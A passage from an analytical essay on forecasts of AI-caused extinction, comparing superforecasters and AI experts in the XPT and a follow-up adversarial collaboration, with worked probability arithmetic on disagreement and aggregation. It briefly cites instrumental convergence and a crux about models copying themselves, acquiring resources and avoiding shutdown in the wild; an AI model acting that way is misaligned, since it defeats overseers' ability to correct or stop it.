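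This can be read as the tournament's best evidence for low estimates. Someone who can predict what both sides will say presumably understands both sides' arguments, and if they understand the case for alarm and still give 0.088%, their estimate deserves attention. Hadshar adds that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, though nobody knows whether they also do on long-range ones.

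The scores may instead measure familiarity with superforecasters. Both groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well, and the superforecasters' whole advantage came from predicting the answers of other members of their own small social group. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about when computers might become capable of subjective experience, AI researchers and policy experts guessed on average that their own group's median answer to one question would be 32%, but it was 50%. They may have known a great deal about the subject and still misjudged their colleagues' views.

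Simple arithmetic might explain why the less worried experts also scored well, which familiarity doesn't. Suppose participants predict that others will give the same estimates as their own. Someone who puts extinction at 0.1% will miss the superforecasters' median of 0.38% by about 0.3 percentage points and the experts' 3% by 2.9. Someone who puts it at 20% will miss by 19.6 and 17. If the XPT scored distance in percentage points, as the 2021 paper proposed, the first person would score much better without any special insight into AI or other people. This is because an estimate can't go below zero, so it can be at most 3 points too low when the median is 3%, but it can be much further above.

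The accuracy study also counts against the first reading. If the top reciprocal scorers gave low estimates because they were better forecasters, low estimates should also be associated with accuracy on the resolved questions, and they aren't. The familiarity reading seems more likely, although we would need more resolved questions to be confident. Until then, the 0.088% deserves no more weight than the 0.38%.

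### What earlier AI would do to the risk estimates

If superforecasters underestimated AI progress, they may have underestimated the risk as well. We can estimate by how much from a survey after the XPT. Participants were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or something that transforms the world as profoundly. In another version of the question, the world economy grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The table gives the medians that Hadshar reports for 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI experts.

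| AI extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, with AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, with very fast growth by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, with AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

A forecaster's overall estimate should be an average of the risk with AGI and the risk without it:

risk = chance of AGI by 2070 × risk with AGI + chance of no AGI by 2070 × risk without it

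Suppose that there is no extinction risk from AI by 2100 unless AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' answers then imply a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070, since 22.5% of 1% is 0.225%, and the experts' answers imply a 33% chance. If both groups raised that chance to 90% because of the past four years' progress, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction would rise to 0.9% and the experts' to 5.4%.

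Correcting both groups' timing would raise the superforecasters' estimate fourfold and the experts' by a factor of 2.7. The experts' figure would then be six times the superforecasters' instead of nine times, but the gap between them would grow from about 1.8 to 4.5 percentage points.

Medians don't combine this neatly. The XPT's superforecasters had a median date of 2060 for advanced AI, which suggests that a typical one thought it more likely than not by 2070. A superforecaster who gave AGI a 50% chance, and extinction a 1% chance if AGI was developed, should have put the overall chance of extinction at 0.5% or more, over twice the actual median. The median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on another, and the two surveys defined both advanced AI and extinction differently. Some participants may also not have checked that their own answers were consistent. The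 result is therefore only a rough guide.

How long before 2070 AGI arrives also matters. If it arrives in 2069, it could kill everyone in only 31 of the years before 2100, compared with 70 if it arrives in 2030. If the superforecasters imagined AGI arriving in about 2055, their 1% for 2100 covers 45 years and their 3% for 2200 covers 145 years, which is roughly 0.02% a year in both cases. At that rate, AGI in 2030 would imply about a 1.5% chance of extinction by 2100.

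The experts' estimate rises only from 6% to 7% after 2100. They seem to think the danger comes mostly in the first decades after AGI, so an earlier arrival would add little to their estimate, which would still be about four times the superforecasters'. Superforecasters apparently see something like a background risk that accumulates over centuries, while experts see a dangerous transition that humanity will probably survive.

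On these assumptions, a superforecaster who fully accepted that AI was coming early would raise their forecast from 0.225% to between 1% and 1.5%. That is a big increase, but the new forecast is still below the 2% that the experts gave without that assumption. It might be higher if fast progress is dangerous in itself, as LEAP's experts believe. The wording of the assumption also matters. When the survey described advanced AI by its effect on economic growth, the experts' median fell to 3% and the superforecasters' stayed at 1%. So few experts answered that a handful of them could have caused that difference.

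### Misjudging capabilities and misjudging harm

A defender of the low forecasts can accept all of this and reply that predicting test scores is a different skill from predicting disasters. An AI system can reach a milestone, such as winning a mathematics medal, without causing a catastrophe. Most of the superforecasters' arguments against extinction, such as the difficulty of reaching people in remote places, don't depend on when AI arrives.

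Some evidence supports the reply. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists about progress predict, but become more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. Mayland similarly argues that self-driving taxis will spread more slowly than the technology improves, because every city has its own regulations and somebody has to build the cars. He expected self-driving vehicles to provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%. If he is right, scepticism about AI's real-world effects will have been justified in this case even though AI itself improved quickly.

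But forecasters have also underestimated developments more closely tied to harm than test scores are. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey gave a 30% chance that during 2025 OpenAI would raise, from "medium" to "high", its rating of the danger that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it. Many respondents had doubted that a model could meaningfully help someone with only basic training. Epoch AI mentions another study in which superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated the same thing. Revenue also counts against the idea that AI is impressive but not useful. Even Epoch AI's optimistic respondents expected revenue of $16 billion for the leading companies they were asked about, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

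None of these errors is about deaths. Even if a model could help a novice make a weapon, the novice would have to want one, and laboratories, police forces or luck may still get in the way. But the errors do remove one reason for giving extinction a low probability, which is that AI wouldn't be able to help with biological weapons, while leaving others intact, such as the difficulty of killing people in remote places. The forecasters' rationales are therefore more useful than their track record for deciding how far a particular forecast should move.

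If forecasting AI progress and forecasting harm are separate skills, as the reply claims, then predicting elections and wars is at least as different from predicting AI extinction as predicting AI test scores is. Anyone who dismisses superforecasters' failure on test scores as irrelevant therefore can't cite their success with elections and wars as a reason to trust them on extinction. The same problem applies to the worried forecasters in Epoch AI's survey, because their good results on benchmarks are no evidence that they understand how a catastrophe would happen.

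### Why outcomes will hardly settle it

In principle, we could wait and see who was right. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) identifies two obstacles to doing so. Feedback about accuracy comes slowly, and nearer events that can stand in for the distant ones are hard to find. The rarity of the event is a third obstacle, and we can calculate how large that obstacle is.

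Suppose 2100 arrives and AI hasn't caused extinction. The superforecasters gave this outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts gave it 97%. The likelihood ratio is 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would now give the superforecasters' forecast a 50.7% chance of being right and the experts' 49.3%.

To reach a ratio of 10 to 1, we would need to multiply 1.03 by itself many times. Using the unrounded figure, the number of comparable, independent non-events required is

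ln 10 / ln (0.9962/0.97) ≈ 86

The twenty-first century will happen only once, so we will never have the repeated outcomes needed to check a probability of AI catastrophe this century. The other AI forecasts in the XPT are not much easier to test by observing that no catastrophe has happened.

| Event that doesn't happen | Superforecasters | AI experts | Likelihood ratio | Non-events needed for 10 to 1 |
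|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 1.03 | 86 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 1.11 | 22 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 1.04 | 52 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 1.003 | about 680 |

The absence of an AI catastrophe by 2031 would be almost no evidence against the experts' forecast, since it would favour the superforecasters' by a likelihood ratio of only 1.003. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence the other way, favouring the experts' forecast by about 7 to 1 if it happened before 2050 and by 35 to 1 if it happened before 2030. Although no one would survive to make the comparison, extinction would favour the experts' forecast by 8 to 1.

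Smaller disasters would come sooner but would give little evidence about which group forecasts better. LEAP's superforecasters gave its smaller AI disaster a 70% chance by 2050, and its experts gave it 62%. If one happens by then, it would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.13.

That leaves questions about AI progress, which the groups disagreed on and which will have answers within a few years. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, so that people can give more weight to whoever does best. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to extrapolate from a short-run record to distant questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) raises the same problem for AI forecasters, which now match the best humans on ordinary questions but may do worse on other kinds, such as those that begin with "if".

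The XPT's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute can then check whether people who are accurate five to eight years ahead view the risk of extinction differently from those who are accurate two or three years ahead. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so the result would favour the experts' view of AI progress by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters' view by only about 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't. Even if he does, the result wouldn't show whether the chance of extinction, given AGI, is closer to 1% or 6%.

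## Why did the two groups barely change each other's minds?

The XPT paid participants to persuade one another and gave them months to do it, but the experts' final median forecast for AI extinction was still eight times the superforecasters'. This is odd to an economist because the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people can't keep disagreeing about a probability if they started with the same probabilities, revise them correctly, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

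To prove this, suppose Maya puts the risk at 30%, Tom puts it at 5%, and both figures are common knowledge. Consider all the situations that their common knowledge leaves open. Maya's private evidence varies across these situations, but it must lead her to 30% in every one, or her estimate wouldn't be common knowledge. The average risk across all of them is therefore 30%. The same reasoning about Tom makes it 5%. Maya and Tom began with the same probabilities, so the average can't be both, and at least one of the assumptions must be false.

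John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) how such people would reach agreement. They take turns announcing and revising their estimates, without having to explain them, and if each could have learned only finitely many things, they agree after finitely many rounds. Suppose Maya and Tom both start at 10%, or odds of 1:9. Maya finds evidence that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, which takes her to 4:9, or 31%. Tom finds separate evidence that is half as likely if one is coming, which takes him to 1:18, or 5%. When Maya announces 31%, Tom can work out that her evidence had a likelihood ratio of 4, and she can work out his in the same way. Both then multiply 1:9 by 4 and by a half, and arrive at 2:9, or 18%.

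For this to work, Tom has to believe that Maya started where he did and that she reads evidence properly. If he thinks she would have said 31% whatever she had found, he learns nothing from her announcement.

### What moved during the tournament

Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris the XPT's figures from before and after the debate. When participants first forecast alone, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%. The final medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the ratio from 12 to 8.

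The gap narrowed only because the experts lowered their forecasts. The superforecasters also lowered theirs slightly, even after months of hearing the experts argue for a higher number.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), the tournament's report, describes "minimal convergence of beliefs", and Karger doubts that even the experts' movement shows much persuasion. The movement is statistically significant by the usual test, but that test treats the forecasts as independent, and these forecasters had been talking to one another. News about AI safety during those months may also have reassured the experts. Some participants left before the end, which can shift a median without anybody changing their mind.

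Karger read many of the exchanges as they happened. In some, an expert would cite Ord's book as the basis for a forecast, a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence, and the two would get no further. In others, someone reminded a teammate of a fact, and the teammate revised the forecast. So people responded to new facts but often gave no weight to another person's estimate.

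### The second attempt

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more support. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

Eleven of the participants, nine superforecasters and two experts, were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected their forecasts to be above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either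 extinction or a collapse that keeps the human population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a call, usually with a moderator, with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

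| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The two groups' ranges didn't overlap at the start or at the end. The concerned group moved much further in percentage points, but the two movements were about the same size in odds. The concerned group's median odds fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, and the sceptics' rose by a fifth.

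Persuasion seems to explain little of the change in forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three said it was because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, and one of them went from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth moved some probability from existential catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typo.

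The groups disagreed about how likely AI was to kill most of humanity, not just about whether a few people would survive. The median concerned participant put the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years at 32%, and the median sceptic put it at 1%.

### Did they understand each other?

After the XPT, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI extinction risk before, and that even a clever person could not absorb them in two months while discussing a dozen other questions. Rosenberg and colleagues quote similar complaints from participants. Peter McCluskey saw no one with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted he was unprepared to explain to intelligent doubters why AI was underhyped. Damien Laird saw teams post fewer comments as the tournament went on. Others recalled that they were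 already tired when superforecasters and experts met, and that comment threads were a poor place to work through a complicated disagreement. Karger accepts that the format may have been at fault, since calls were optional and nobody guided the arguments.

The second study fixed most of these problems, but the groups still hardly changed their views. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants understood each other by the end. He said there is no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement when 50 to 100 had not.

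The way the institute chose the sceptics weakens this result, though. They had to have finished the XPT with a forecast below 1%, so anyone the XPT had persuaded to go higher was ineligible. People who weren't persuaded by four months of argument are less likely than others to be persuaded by another two months of it.

To check whether the groups understood each other, the institute asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group's account of the sceptics' case closely matched the sceptics' own. Both lists included the number of things that would have to go wrong, the difficulty of killing everyone, the lack of real examples behind the theory, and the likelihood that humans would bring dangerous systems under control. The sceptics also described the concerned group's case well. They mentioned the speed of progress, the difficulty of giving AI the right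 goals, the commercial pressure to be careless, and instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study points out that the sceptics' account left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive. This omission is serious because the argument is close to the root of the disagreement. The lists also pool the answers of eleven people, so a group's list can be complete even if no member could have written it alone. And the institute judged for itself how well the lists matched. It didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them, and some volunteered that it hadn't.

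Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement as an explanation "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because although lack of time and effort can't explain much of the gap, the sceptics may have been able to list the arguments for alarm without seeing how they fit together.

### The search for cruxes

A disagreement about 2100 would be easier to settle if it came from different expectations about the next few years. Participants therefore looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of existential catastrophe. They and the institute came up with about 250 and made forecasts on the best few dozen, nearly all of which were due to resolve by 2030.

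A good crux has a real chance of going either way and makes a large difference when it does. To show how good a typical participant's best crux was, Rosenberg and colleagues describe an imaginary concerned person who starts at 25%. This person gives some event a 20% chance. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate rises to 29.7%. The two possibilities average out at the starting point, as they must:

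0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The person has a 20% chance of moving down by 18.8 points and an 80% chance of moving up by 4.7, so they move about 7.5 points on average. An infallible oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would move them to either 0% or 100%, an average of 37.5 points. By this measure, the crux is a fifth as informative as the oracle. Rosenberg and colleagues instead use a logarithmic measure of information, which makes the crux about 5% as informative.

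Sceptics can't expect to learn something that dramatically raises their estimate of the risk. Someone who puts it at 0.1% can't consistently think there's more than a 10% chance that they'll later put it above 1%, because their present estimate would then have to be higher than 0.1%.

A crux that changes one person's mind won't necessarily bring two people closer to agreement. The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The table shows the pair of participants for whom it had the median effect, a sceptic and a member of the concerned group, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

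| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

An alarming finding would push them further apart, since Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. They would come closer only if nothing alarming turned up. The expected gap therefore depends on how likely an alarming finding is, which Blake puts at 15% and Yael at 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues use a compromise of about 22% and report that the gap would narrow by 1.2 points. Weighting the gaps in the table by that probability gives a narrowing of 1.0 point. Rosenberg and colleagues apparently got a different figure because they calculated the percentage reduction on their logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap.

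Even this small convergence comes entirely from the compromise. If we use Yael's own 31.5% chance of a dangerous finding, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because she can't expect her estimate to fall on average. Blake, who puts the chance at 15%, expects the gap to shrink to 20.9 points because he thinks Yael overrates the chance of a dangerous finding.

Several popular topics were not useful cruxes. The median person in each group wouldn't have changed their estimate if the American economy grew by 4% a year to 2030, or if the United States required tests of AI systems before release. Neither group expected to become much more worried if AI solved novel mathematical problems. The sceptics' estimate would have risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's median would have been lower if AI succeeded than if it failed. By their own account, AI's rapid progress in mathematics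 since 2023 should have done little to settle their argument.

However, people may be poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants mostly said new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but several then lowered their estimates because of the political response to GPT-4. They were also asked how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents. Their median estimate was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. The finding that the best crux closes 5% of the gap rests on many answers of this kind, from 22 people.

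### Whose opinions counted as evidence

Each group's most informative question due by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put AI extinction at 5% or more by 2030. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of existential catastrophe. The likelihood ratios below use participants' answers to estimate how strong they thought this evidence would be. They are rough because they compare each group's starting median with its median if the event happens.

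| If this happens by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median reaches 5% | 0.1% to 1% (ratio about 10) | 25% to 28% (about 1.2) |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | No change (1) | 25% to 6% (about 0.2) |

Both groups therefore thought opinions could be strong evidence if they came from the right people. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that if people whose reasoning they trusted had changed their minds, something convincing must have happened, rather than planning to defer to their peers. One sceptic, under the pseudonym Gus, said there was no clear reason to follow the alignment researchers if they changed their minds, since they thought so differently and hadn't been convincing so far.

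This lack of trust stops Maya and Tom from agreeing. A sceptic learns nothing from an alignment researcher's forecast if the sceptic thinks it came from a worthless kind of reasoning.

### Closer answers over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about longer periods and a wider set of bad outcomes. Besides extinction, these included AI causing the loss of half the population or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

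| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40% instead of 30%, because medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent. Even so, the figures show that the concerned group expects the danger to come this century, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium.

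Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important areas of thinking. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics expected a long delay because the last few tasks would still need people, robots would improve slowly, and society might choose not to use what it had built. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would be developed but not widely deployed by 2100, while the concerned group gave 4%.

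The two groups' forecasts are closer for a wider set of outcomes, even without extending the period beyond 2100. The concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, but less than five times for the wider set. The sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, to people misusing AI in a way that badly damages well-being this century. The groups disagreed most about AI deliberately causing extinction without human misuse, which the concerned group put at 12% and the sceptics at 0.02%.

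The two groups' similar forecasts for the next thousand years, 30% and 40%, do not establish that they share a view of the distant future. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting over such a period, and people might give figures like these when they have very little idea. Several sceptics, however, regarded even their low forecasts for this century as worrying, and Gus wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

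### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagreed about more than AI. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group pointed to what happened to other animals, including the large mammals of most continents, when a more intelligent species arrived.

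One concerned participant, under the pseudonym Teshi, described how these starting points lead to different calculations. Sceptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group multiplies the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. For example, if extinction requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 30% chance, the risk is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If survival requires five independent things to go right, each with a 95% chance, the chance of survival is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the risk is about 23%. The individual probabilities sound moderate in both cases, and the results are close to the two groups' medians.

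Neither calculation contains an error, but each assumes an answer to what happens if nobody does anything special. The gap in the sceptics' summary matters because someone who takes the concerned group's points about goals and incentives as steps that must all happen before disaster will multiply their probabilities and get a small number. The concerned group meant those points as reasons why disaster is the normal outcome.

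Aumann's theorem assumes a common starting probability, which the two groups lacked. Evidence that both groups interpret the same way doesn't change the ratio between their odds. The initial medians of 25% and 0.1% are odds of 1:3 and 1:999, which differ by a factor of 333. If both groups saw something ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, they would move to 10:3 and 10:999, or 77% and 1%, and the factor would still be 333. Their percentages would converge only if the evidence was strong enough to push both close to 0% or 100%, and eight weeks of reading and conversation provided nothing that strong.

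Some of the difference could still be investigated, for example by checking how often long theoretical arguments about the future have proved correct. Rosenberg and colleagues would like to know whether people who trust such arguments are better or worse forecasters, and whether they also trust them on other subjects. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argues that if the concerned group relies on this sort of reasoning only for AI, it may be special pleading. Another reader suggests the innocent explanation that anyone who expects the future to break with the past has to offer a theory, because historical precedent supports the opposite view.

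A third reader thinks the concerned group's failure to persuade is strong evidence against its case. If clever people with good records aren't persuaded by an argument, even though they have little to lose by admitting that the risk is 2% or 3%, the argument probably isn't good enough. The failure is some evidence, but how much depends on how the sceptics would have responded to a sound argument. People who distrust every long theoretical argument will reject the good ones along with the bad, so their rejection is weak evidence about any particular one.

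### Looking for confirmation

Karger and colleagues write that the lack of movement in the XPT is less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought than if they weighed the evidence like ideal reasoners. Participants may have done this more freely on questions about the distant future, where they would never be shown to be wrong. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

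Other explanations fit the first finding equally well. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous in twenty years, for reasons that have little to do with next year's test scores, will also make ordinary short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones. The second finding is better evidence of a blind spot, since people who assume others share their fears probably haven't listened closely to those who don't.

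Both findings are about the worried side, but the explanation also applies to superforecasters, who faced no more risk of embarrassment over their 2100 forecasts than anyone else did. Their mistakes are harder to detect in percentage points, because nobody can underestimate a median of 3% by more than three points. A fair test would use odds to compare how far each side misjudged the other.

### Was it a mistake?

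Unlike Maya and Tom, the participants had different starting points and doubted each other's methods. Failing to agree would have been irrational for Maya and Tom, but two perfectly careful people in the participants' position can hear each other out and still disagree. That leaves open whether the participants had good enough grounds for their doubts.

Giving the other side's opinion no weight is hard to defend. Neither group had a record of forecasting extinction, but the superforecasters had succeeded in geopolitics and the specialists knew about AI, and each of these should count for something. The Forecasting Research Institute later found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the XPT's short-run questions. Participants couldn't have known this in 2022 or 2023, but they had no evidence that the other group was incompetent except its answer to the disputed question.

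A little more trust would not have brought the two groups' forecasts close together. If each group had treated the other's view as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 in its favour, the concerned group would have moved from odds of 1:3 to 1:6, or about 14%, and the sceptics from 1:999 to 2:999, or 0.2%. The concerned group's figure would still have been about 70 times the sceptics'. The groups actually moved to 20% and 0.12%, which implies ratios of about 1.3 and 1.2 even if all of the movement was due to the other side's influence, and half of the concerned participants who moved attributed their change to the news.

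Some participants may also have adjusted their forecasts for the other side's views before the study began. All the sceptics had spent months in the XPT and knew that specialists were more worried than they were, so their 0.10% forecast could already include an adjustment. This explanation works less well for the XPT's strong believers in AI risk, who overestimated other people's forecasts. Learning that most of those forecasts were lower than they had supposed should have given them a reason to lower their own.

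The superforecasters' 0.38% is therefore best read as their own weighing of the arguments. They had heard the experts' case and knew the experts' numbers, but their median didn't rise, so it is hard to see the figure as combining both groups' judgement. Surviving months of debate adds less to its credibility than it would if the superforecasters had been willing to treat the experts' conclusions as evidence. The experts' 3% is also mostly their own weighing, although it had fallen from 6% during the tournament. If the experts came down partly out of respect for the superforecasters' opinion, anyone who averages 3% with 0.38% is giving that opinion more weight than they realise.

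## Does combining forecasts count the same reasons twice?

The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% each already combine many people's views, and a reader can combine them further by averaging the two. A reader can also extremise, which means moving the average further from 50% on the theory that the contributors know different things. A third method is to treat every forecaster who agrees as a separate witness and revise one's own estimate once for each. These methods treat shared reasons very differently, and people often confuse them.

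*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) uses an example with two coins to show that no formula can find the right combined forecast from the individual forecasts alone. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone takes one at random, flips it and gets heads. A forecaster who sees the flip should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3, because the odds start at 1:1 and heads is twice as likely from that coin. Now suppose two forecasters both say 2/3, and we don't know whether they watched the same flip. If they did, the right combined forecast is still 2/3. If they watched separate flips of that coin, the odds double twice, to 4:1, and the right combined forecast is 4/5.

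### Averages

An average can't multiply evidence. If a thousand people all say 0.4%, their average is 0.4%, whether they worked separately or copied one another.

Different kinds of average can give very different results, though. Besides the median and the mean, forecasting researchers often use the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the odds of *n* forecasters together and takes the *n*th root. For the five invented forecasts used earlier to explain medians (0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 2% and 30%), the median is 0.4%, the geometric mean of odds is 0.5% and the mean is 6.5%. For the pair 0.38% and 3%, the geometric mean of odds is 1.1% and the mean is 1.7%.

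All of these averages can still give a shared reason too much weight. Suppose ten forecasters start from 10%, or odds of 1:9. All ten know a reason for calm that halves the odds, and one of them also knows a reason for alarm that doubles them. The two reasons cancel, so the forecaster who knows both correctly says 10%, while the other nine say 5.3%. The median is 5.3%, the geometric mean of odds is 5.6% and the mean is 5.7%. The reason for calm has its full effect on all three, but the reason for alarm has no effect on the median and only a tenth of its proper effect on the two means.

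The average gives the reason for alarm almost no weight because only one person knew it, even though nobody has counted the reason for calm twice. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, points out that shared information can bias the mean even when the crowd is large and skilled. Recruiting more people who know only the common reason makes the problem worse. The bias can equally go the other way if worried specialists all know the same reason for alarm and only one has noticed a good reason for calm.

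The Forecasting Research Institute found that medians beat individual forecasters on the XPT's resolved questions, so a median is a sensible default. But its value depends on who was invited. The median of all 117 people who answered the XPT's question about AI extinction would probably be nearer 0.38% than 3%, because 88 of them were superforecasters.

### How many opinions is a crowd worth?

When we treat agreement between forecasters as confirmation, we can count their shared reasons more than once. To correct for this, we need to know how many independent opinions would provide as much evidence as the group's overlapping ones.

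Suppose that everyone's estimate contains an error, that the errors are typically the same size, and that any two people's errors have correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, one person's error tells us nothing about another's, and if *r* is 1, everybody makes the same mistake. Let *v* be the variance of one person's error (its average squared size). The average of *n* estimates then has an error with variance

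*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With fully independent people, this would be *v* divided by the number of people. So the group is as good as an independent group of size

effective number of opinions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This is the simplest case of the model in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which shows that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones. The equivalent number of independent sources can never exceed 1/*r*, however many people join. The table applies the model to ten forecasters and to the two XPT groups that answered the question about AI extinction.

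| Forecasters | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 29 (AI experts) | 7.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 88 (superforecasters) | 9.1 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If forecasts have a correlation of 0.3, going from 10 forecasters to 88 adds the equivalent of about half an independent opinion. The superforecasters outnumber the AI experts three to one, but this adds almost no information if forecasts within each group are that correlated. A difference in correlation would matter far more, since 29 experts at 0.1 would provide more than twice as many independent opinions as 88 superforecasters at 0.3.

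In the formula, *r* is the correlation between forecasters' errors, and agreement between their answers doesn't show that their errors are correlated. Ten thermometers might agree because they are all accurate, or because a technician set them all three degrees too low. We could find out which by checking the temperature some other way. We have no such check for forecasts of human extinction, so any value of *r* for the XPT is a judgement about how far the forecasters' reasons overlap.

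### Ten forecasters and one reader

Suppose a reader puts the chance of extinction at 10% and would treat one skilled forecaster's low forecast as evidence against extinction with a likelihood ratio of 2. That forecast would lower the reader's estimate to 5.3%. Now suppose ten such forecasters all give low forecasts.

If the reader treats them as independent, the odds halve ten times. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, they go from 1:9 to 1:9,216, a probability of about 0.01%.

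If their errors have a correlation of 0.3 and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the ten count as about 2.7 independent opinions (10/3.7). The odds then halve 2.7 times, which divides them by about 6.5 (2^2.7). They fall from 1:9 to about 1:59, so the reader's estimate is 1.7%.

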